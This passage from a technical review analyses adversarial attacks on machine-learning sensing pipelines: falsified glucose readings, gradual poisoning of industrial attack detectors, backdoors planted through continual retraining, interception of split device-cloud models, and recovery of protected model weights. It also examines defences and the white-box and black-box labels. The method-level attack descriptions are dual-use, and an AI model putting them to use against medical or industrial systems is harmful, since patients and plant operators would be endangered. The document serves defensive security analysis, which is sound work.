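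The study also assumes that the attacker ignores the detector. An attacker who knew about it could choose readings that fool the prediction model and also look normal to the detector, and the researchers acknowledge that this could reduce recall. They measured recall separately for more and less vulnerable patients, but did not do the same for false alarms. A detector that learns what is normal from people with steady glucose might raise false alarms most often for people with unsteady glucose.

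A different approach is to limit the damage that a wrong prediction can do. *GlucOS* (2024), a security design for automated insulin delivery, restricts the dose that a predictive model may request. In simulations of three virtual patients, it kept glucose in the target range more than 70% of the time on average, even when a malicious algorithm tried to deliver ten times the necessary insulin. The glucose readings in that experiment were true. If the safety limit itself depends on the glucose sensor, a false reading could distort the limit as well.

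### When the cloud retrains on altered readings

If a provider later trains its model on altered readings, evasion becomes poisoning, and the effect can continue after the attacker stops. In their 2024 study, Elnawawy and colleagues note that many medical systems retrain periodically on recent patient data. They consider poisoning harder than evasion because it takes more false readings, but say that a hospital device shared by many patients could supply them over time.

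Industrial plants change as equipment ages, so operators periodically retrain the detectors that watch for attacks. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes a system that adds new sensor values to its training data only if they raised no alarm, and shows that this rule doesn't fully protect the detector. A sudden false water level would trigger an alarm, but a small deviation may not, and after retraining the detector treats that deviation as normal. The attacker can eventually get it to accept a level that it would have flagged at the start. The attacker needs patience and must either know the retraining schedule or send false readings repeatedly. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) examines the same kind of gradual poisoning by an attacker who has only a malicious sensor and cannot enter the plant's protected network.

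False data can also enter an archive by accident or through careless record-keeping. Ozbek and colleagues trained 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment test plant after adding attack records labelled as normal, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean training set. Detectors that compare a reading with its closest neighbours degraded most. Once an attack record is in the archive, a similar attack has a "normal" neighbour. Those that summarise the whole dataset, such as principal component analysis, were more stable, and neural networks fell in between. A detector's score on clean data did not predict how well it would tolerate the mislabelled records.

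Random noise in genuine records did much less harm, but the researchers tested only one small noise level and warn against generalising from it. They also set every detector's alarm threshold using clean, labelled data. A plant with a contaminated archive might not have any, so the damage in practice could be greater.

Retraining can also create a true backdoor. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (Salish and Kuniyilh, 2026) describes compromised devices that send data with a hidden trigger to a cloud model that keeps learning. Its training method protects the weights that mattered for earlier tasks so that the model doesn't forget them, and this can also preserve the backdoor. With a trigger in 20% of the normal class's training data, the model's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on clean data was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the original model.

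The evidence for the attack itself is thin. Salish and Kuniyilh report an F1 score of about 0.7 on triggered data as a success, but do not make clear whether it measures the attack or the model's remaining accuracy. They tested on records of network traffic, not sensor readings. Their attacker can also see the training error for each sample, which would normally be inaccessible from a compromised thermometer.

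A provider can reduce the risk by keeping a fixed set of verified readings and testing every retrained model on it before release. This would reveal a general loss of accuracy but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the set. Such a set is also hard to obtain. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* criticises existing defences for depending on trusted datasets and proposes using language models to find and correct suspicious labels.

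### Authentication, plausibility checks and second sensors

Message authentication is the best defence against alteration in transit, because it doesn't depend on whether a reading looks right. If the glucose sensor attached an authentication tag to each reading, the app would reject any that the Bluetooth attacker had changed, however plausible the value, and there would be almost no false alarms.

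Sensor authentication is hard to add to medical systems. According to Elnawawy and colleagues' 2024 study, Dreamed Advisor Pro works with every approved finger-prick meter and nine models of continuous sensor, which patients connect at home. The app's maker cannot add authentication to another company's sensor, so either the manufacturers would have to agree on a standard or the app would have to support fewer devices.

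Authentication doesn't help if the reading is already false when the device attaches the tag. According to the 2024 study, this could happen with glucose meters through firmware flaws that let an attacker change the readings, or through electromagnetic interference that disturbs the measurement. End-to-end authentication from the watch would stop a malicious phone from carrying out Chathoth and Lee's attack, but not malicious software on the watch.

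Plausibility checks examine only the values, so they work wherever the alteration took place. They also catch ordinary faults. In a study cited by Mitra and colleagues, more than 80% of the reports from hospitals, manufacturers and patients about problems with machine-learning medical devices concerned missing or wrong input data. For most manufacturers, such faults are a stronger reason to install these checks than any attack so far.

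The simplest check, a permitted range, would not stop the glucose attack, since the researchers kept every value within what a patient can really have. A limit on the rate of change would be more useful. A jump from 90 to 180 mg/dL between two readings five minutes apart is a rise of 18 mg/dL a minute, far faster than glucose normally rises. The researchers describe limits on the altered values but none on how quickly they may change, so a rate limit might catch some of their attacks. It would be less useful for motion data, because acceleration does change abruptly when someone stumbles or sits down. *ReLATE+* (2025), a framework for detecting altered time series, lists both attacks that concentrate their changes in a few values and attacks that move along the whole gradient, and a check tuned to one kind may miss the other.

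A second sensor helps if the attacker cannot reach it too. In the 2024 glucose study, the attacker could not alter the finger-prick readings, so a patient who pricked a finger before taking an unusually large dose would notice the false reading. The group's later design allows the patient to repeat the measurement after an alarm, but using the same sensor and Bluetooth link adds no independent evidence. In the data-fusion simulation, even 20 sensors gave little protection once an attacker controlled eight of them. Luo and colleagues suggest hiding the fusion centre's decisions, which their attacker needs for training, and looking for groups of devices that deviate together.

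Each extra sensor adds expense, uses power or, with a finger-prick, causes some pain. A step counter doesn't justify these burdens, but a large insulin dose or any other irreversible decision does. For other decisions, designers can authenticate each reading as close to the sensor as possible and use plausibility checks for problems that arise before that point.

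## Which tampering points are white-box and which are black-box

People often label attacks on a sensing pipeline by where they happen. They count attacks on the device as white-box because the customer has the device and can read the model on it. They count attacks on data in transit as black-box because the provider keeps the cloud model, and outsiders can only send it inputs and see its answers.

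This reasoning fits two ordinary cases: anyone who downloads a phone app with an unprotected model file gets the weights, while a thief who alters a stolen watch's readings on their way to a private gait model does not. But it assumes that data in transit always travel to a cloud model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues say that running a model locally narrows the attack surface to the device itself, which is true of a watch that reads only its own sensors. GaitFM, however, runs on a phone and receives some of its motion data over Bluetooth. An attacker could read the model out of their own copy of the app and then alter those data on the Bluetooth link, which would be a white-box attack on data in transit. Conversely, an attacker with malware on a watch can alter readings bound for a cloud model whose weights they have never seen, which is a black-box attack carried out on the device.

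The table separates what the attacker sees from what they can change, and from whether they learn the outcome.

| Tampering point | What the attacker can see of the model | What the attacker can change | Whether the result comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nothing | The physical signal, or the readings on the wires to the chip | Only if the device visibly acts on it |
| Device storage | The stored model, unless the manufacturer has encrypted it or locked the chip | With write access, the model and the code around it | Yes, while the attacker has the device |
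| Running process | Decrypted weights and intermediate values, except inside a trusted execution environment | Readings, values in memory and the answer | Yes, if the model runs there |
| Radio link | Nothing, or the intermediate values of a split model | Messages that carry no authentication tag | Only if the answer crosses the same link in readable form |
| Broker | Nothing, or the intermediate values of a split model | Messages on topics where the attacker may publish; every message, if they control the broker | Only if the service publishes the answer where the attacker can read it |
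| Update channel | The model file, if the attacker can download and open it | The model or firmware on every device that accepts the update | Only from a device the attacker can also observe |

An attacker can learn about the model at one point in the pipeline and tamper at another, so whether an attack is white-box or black-box depends on everything the attacker has seen, not on where they tamper.

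### Device models that the attacker cannot read

Huang and colleagues distinguish getting a model's file from recovering a usable model, because developers may use their own encryption or an unusual machine-learning framework. Some researchers attack a model without trying to open its file. In a study that Huang and colleagues review, Cao and colleagues recorded the outputs that Android apps gave for chosen inputs and trained surrogate models on the results. The attack was black-box even though the models were on devices the researchers controlled.

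A locked microcontroller is the clearest case of black-box access because the attacker sees only labels. Huckelberry and colleagues describe their attacker as black-box, but the attacker runs white-box methods on a surrogate model. They use "grey-box" for attacks in which the attacker sees the model's scores. In the NIST taxonomy, seeing scores is a form of query access, so an attacker with no other access is black-box.

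The terms "white-box" and "black-box" also don't rank attacks by the damage they do. Huckelberry and colleagues compare their results with those of Costa and Pinto, who attacked the same kinds of model. On the 8-bit object classifier, an attack that used only the model's predicted labels cut accuracy from 87.5% to 6.5%, while the surrogate attack cut it to 38.0% and the best score-based attack to 67.8%. The label-only attack had the least information and did the most damage, but it needed thousands of queries for each picture.

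The attacks ranked differently on the person detector. The label-only attacks had no effect, and the surrogate attack reduced performance by 12.7 percentage points. The best score-based attack reduced it by 26.4 points, but changed some pixels about ten times as much. The number of possible answers, the number of queries and the permitted size of the change all affected the results, and the terms "white-box" and "black-box" don't specify any of them.

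Whether a trusted execution environment makes a device model black-box, even to its owner, depends on how much leaks. *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning* (Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who extracts a small amount of information from the isolated area through a side channel. The channel is too slow to carry the weights, but it could carry the intermediate values of the calculation or the key that protects the device's messages, which would give the attacker more than the model's answers but much less than the full model.

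Designs that protect only some of the weights can leak more. Huang and colleagues describe ArrowMatch, an attack on large language models whose developers disguised the weights left outside the isolated area. The attack recovered the private weights by comparing the disguised weights with the public ones the developers had started from.

An attacker who can read the model on their own device may still not know the weights on the victim's. For example, a watch that retrains every night on its owner's pulse soon has weights that no other watch has. An attacker who buys the same product learns the architecture, preprocessing and factory weights, but not the victim's current weights, and so has white-box access to their own watch and grey-box access to the victim's.

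### Cloud models that are not secret

If a provider runs a model with published weights instead of training its own, an attacker can download the weights and compute gradients locally. The attacker still has to find out which model the provider uses, how the service prepares its readings, and whether the provider has retrained the model on private data. If it hasn't, the attack can be fully white-box even if the attacker hasn't compromised the provider's server.

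A provider may also ship a version of its cloud model for offline use, which creates a problem similar to the one app developers face when they release the same app on two systems. In one study that Huang and colleagues review, researchers attacked models in iPhone apps using the companion Android apps as surrogates.

An attacker can use a related version of a model as a useful but imperfect guide to the target. *A Tale of Two Models* (2022) studied models that developers had adapted from a server version to run on devices. Its attack, DIVA, calculates a perturbation that makes the device version fail while hardly affecting the server version, so a developer who checks the same input on the server will probably see nothing wrong. The attack still worked when the attacker had only the device version. Because the two versions can disagree about an altered input, a perturbation calculated on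 a phone's copy may not work against the cloud model.

### An interceptor who never sees the answer

The other extreme is an attacker who cannot query the cloud model at all. Someone intercepting data between a hospital monitor and a server may see every reading but none of the model's outputs, because those appear on a nurse's screen. Liu and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who can access the model's inputs and outputs, so this attacker has less access than their lowest category requires. The NIST definition treats querying as optional, so "black-box" there covers both this attacker and one with unlimited access to the model's scores.

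An attack may be possible even without feedback from the target classifier. *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models* (2019) proposed training a network to produce misleading inputs in real time without first seeing the classifier's outputs.

### A model split between device and cloud

Split models fit the labels worst. The device computes the early layers $f_e$ and sends the intermediate values $h = f_e(x)$ to a server, which computes the remaining layers $f_c$. The complete model is

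$$f(x) = f_c(f_e(x)).$$

An attacker can know one half and not the other, and can listen to $h$ or change it without knowing either.

Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy (2025), in *AdVAR-DNN*, studied an interceptor who knows neither half, cannot see the original pictures and gets no answers. The interceptor first collects many intermediate values and uses them to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each set of values into a short code and rebuilds the values from it. In one configuration, the code had 32 numbers in place of 100,352. During the attack, the interceptor blends the code of the genuine message, $z_o$, with the code of another one, $z_t$:

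$$z_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,z_o + \alpha\,z_t.$$

The interceptor rebuilds intermediate values from the blend and sends them to the server. The strength $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the interceptor only compresses and rebuilds the genuine message, to 1, where the other message replaces it completely. The experiments tested three image classifiers on pictures of 100 kinds of object. The table gives the accuracy for some of the points where the networks were cut.

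| Network and last layer on the device | No interference | Rebuilt only ($\alpha = 0$) | Full strength ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, layer 12 | 82.2% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| VGG19, layer 16 | 82.2% | 50.06% | 42.45% |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 82.2% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | 77.97% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| MobileNet, layer 20 | 69.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The autoencoder alone causes much of the damage, without any calculated deception. On MobileNet, rebuilding the genuine values was enough to reduce accuracy to 2%. In their later tables, Yousefi and Debroy count this as a 97% attack success rate at zero strength. At full strength, the server receives values rebuilt from another picture. If it classifies them correctly, its answer will match the original picture only by chance, about 1 time in 100, which fits most of the last column. Layer 16 of VGG19 is an exception that is hard to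 explain.

The most convincing result is for VGG19 at layer 20, where rebuilding barely reduced accuracy but replacement eliminated it. However, layer 20 is the last convolutional layer, so the device has already done nearly all the computation that splitting the model is meant to offload. A weak sensor would have to hand over the computation at a much earlier layer, where the attack was cruder and easier to notice.

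Yousefi and colleagues assume that the interceptor can read and change the messages, and treat how it gains this access as out of scope. Their argument that encryption is hard to fit on IoT devices is weak here, because a device that can run 20 layers of VGG19 and transmit 100,352 numbers per picture can surely compute an authentication tag of a few bytes.

*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) looks for the altered values statistically instead. Its detector learns what genuine values look like during a period without attacks, then flags values that its own autoencoder rebuilds badly. Noise is the main difficulty. An earlier type of detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of genuine messages without noise and 30.1% with it, although even severe noise reduced the VGG19 classifier's accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points. With added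 measures that tolerate a few extreme values, the new detector reached an AUROC of up to 90%, meaning it ranks a random altered message as more suspicious than a random genuine one up to 90% of the time. Under heavy noise, it did little better than chance.

Yousefi and Debroy call their setting "semi-gray-box" because the detector has information about the noise but not about the classifier's weights. The label here describes the defender's knowledge, while the attacker in the paper is black-box.

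Eavesdropping on intermediate values can also help an attacker who tampers elsewhere. In the 2025 study by Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, the attacker uses the messages to train a better surrogate, without altering them. The values arrive as one long list, so the attacker must first recover their original arrangement. Values from neighbouring parts of a picture tend to rise and fall together, which leaves a repeating pattern in their correlations that reveals the width. With 512 messages, the method found the correct width in every case the researchers tested.

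The attacker then trains the surrogate to reproduce the intermediate values and, where available, the answers. The researchers trained theirs on 5,000 small colour photographs and calculated perturbations that changed no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255. These fooled the target 96% of the time, compared with 61% for a surrogate trained without the intermediate values. A surrogate trained without any answers from the target also did well, but the researchers tested it in attacks that queried the target as they ran, so those attacks still relied on feedback from the target.

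Rossolini, Brau and colleagues call their setting a relaxed form of black-box, while the NIST taxonomy would probably count it as grey-box. Their attacker needs pictures together with the intermediate values they produce. A passive interceptor who sees only the values lacks the pictures, but a customer of the service can supply their own. The attacker also has to perturb the picture before the device processes it. In a sensing pipeline, the attacker could therefore learn from the traffic of their own device but would still need a way to alter what someone else's device records.

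In *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has access to the whole device half of the model, $f_e$, but none of the cloud half, $f_c$. The attacker computes a single perturbation for use on many inputs, aiming to distort the intermediate values so that the cloud half misjudges them. The researchers report that the attack transfers strongly to the cloud half on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attack is white-box towards $f_e$ and black-box towards $f_c$, so neither label fits the complete model.

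Privacy researchers have had to decide which half of the model the labels refer to. They usually study attackers who rebuild the picture from the intermediate values, a threat that *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) attributes to interceptors and curious cloud providers. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) defines all three labels by knowledge of the device half alone. *Privacy-Preserving Autoencoder for Collaborative Object Detection* (2024) adds a "query-free" attacker, who has the entire cloud half but can neither see nor query the device half. Focusing on access to the device half makes sense for rebuilding a picture, because only that half has transformed it, but it doesn't suit tampering, where the attacker needs to know how both halves respond.

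An attacker can also read intermediate values without changing them. In *Position Matters* (2026), the cloud provider tries to learn about the user's picture but runs its half of the model correctly. This breaches confidentiality but does not change the model's decisions.

### Write access and crude falsification

Changing a model takes write access, which neither the white-box nor the black-box label covers. Someone who steals the publisher's signing key could replace the model on every watch without inspecting the old one. An attacker needs to understand the model to make a small, hidden change to its weights, but not to replace the whole file.

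Crudely falsifying sensor readings requires no knowledge of the model, only some knowledge of the system, such as the temperature at which the cold store's alarm sounds. An attacker who can change the returned decision from "stranger" to "owner" doesn't need to falsify readings, because the change replaces the model's output.

These attackers know nothing about the model's weights, so hiding the weights more carefully would not protect a provider against any of them. They could all be called black-box, but that label is misleading because it suggests that the model's secrecy hinders them.

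### The case for keeping the labels

The labels remain useful, familiar shorthand, and for a complete model in one place they convey most of what an evaluator needs to know. An evaluator who reads that a defence withstood white-box attacks, for example, can infer that the defence did not depend on secret weights.

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" don't describe an attacker's ability to change anything, and more precise definitions would not fix that. Better definitions would help with the usual objection, which is that researchers apply the labels inconsistently. *Inference Attacks* (2024), a survey, notes that one paper calls an attack based on a model's confidence scores grey-box, while another calls the same kind of attack black-box.

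*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) already listed access to the model's input separately from knowledge of the model. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, keeps the term "black-box" but also specifies whether the attacker interacts with the model, whether they see scores or only decisions, and whether they use the training data.

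The labels should therefore describe what an attacker knows about a named model, or a named half of one. "White-box towards the device half" is clearer than "a white-box tampering point", because attackers with very different knowledge can use the same point.

### What a fuller threat model should state

Liu and colleagues describe an adversary by goal, knowledge, ability and strategy, a scheme that Biggio and colleagues developed in 2013. For a sensing pipeline, ability should be split into what the attacker can observe and what they can alter, because observation and alteration often happen at different points. The description should also name the protections assumed to be missing. The table applies this scheme to the interceptor studied by Yousefi and colleagues.

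| Item | What to state | The interceptor in *AdVAR-DNN* |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any error, or one particular decision | Any wrong label, given with high confidence |
| Knowledge | Weights, layers, preprocessing and training data, for each part of the model | None of these at the start |
| Observation | Readings, intermediate values or answers; how many, and in what detail | 50,000 sets of intermediate values, though more than about 2,000 added little; no answers |
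| Alteration | What the attacker changes, at which point, by how much, and whether they can write to the model | All the intermediate values in transit, with no fixed limit on size; no access to the model |
| Missing protections | Encryption, authentication, access control or locked storage | Encryption and authentication between device and server |

A description of an attack on a sensor or running device should also state how much time the attacker has. An attacker who needs an hour to calculate a perturbation can prepare a sticker for a car's number plate, which Huckelberry and colleagues suggest could hide the car from parking detectors. That attacker cannot alter a heart reading that the server expects within a second.

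The row on missing protections is the most useful to a designer, because authenticated messages would stop this interceptor no matter how much they knew about the model.
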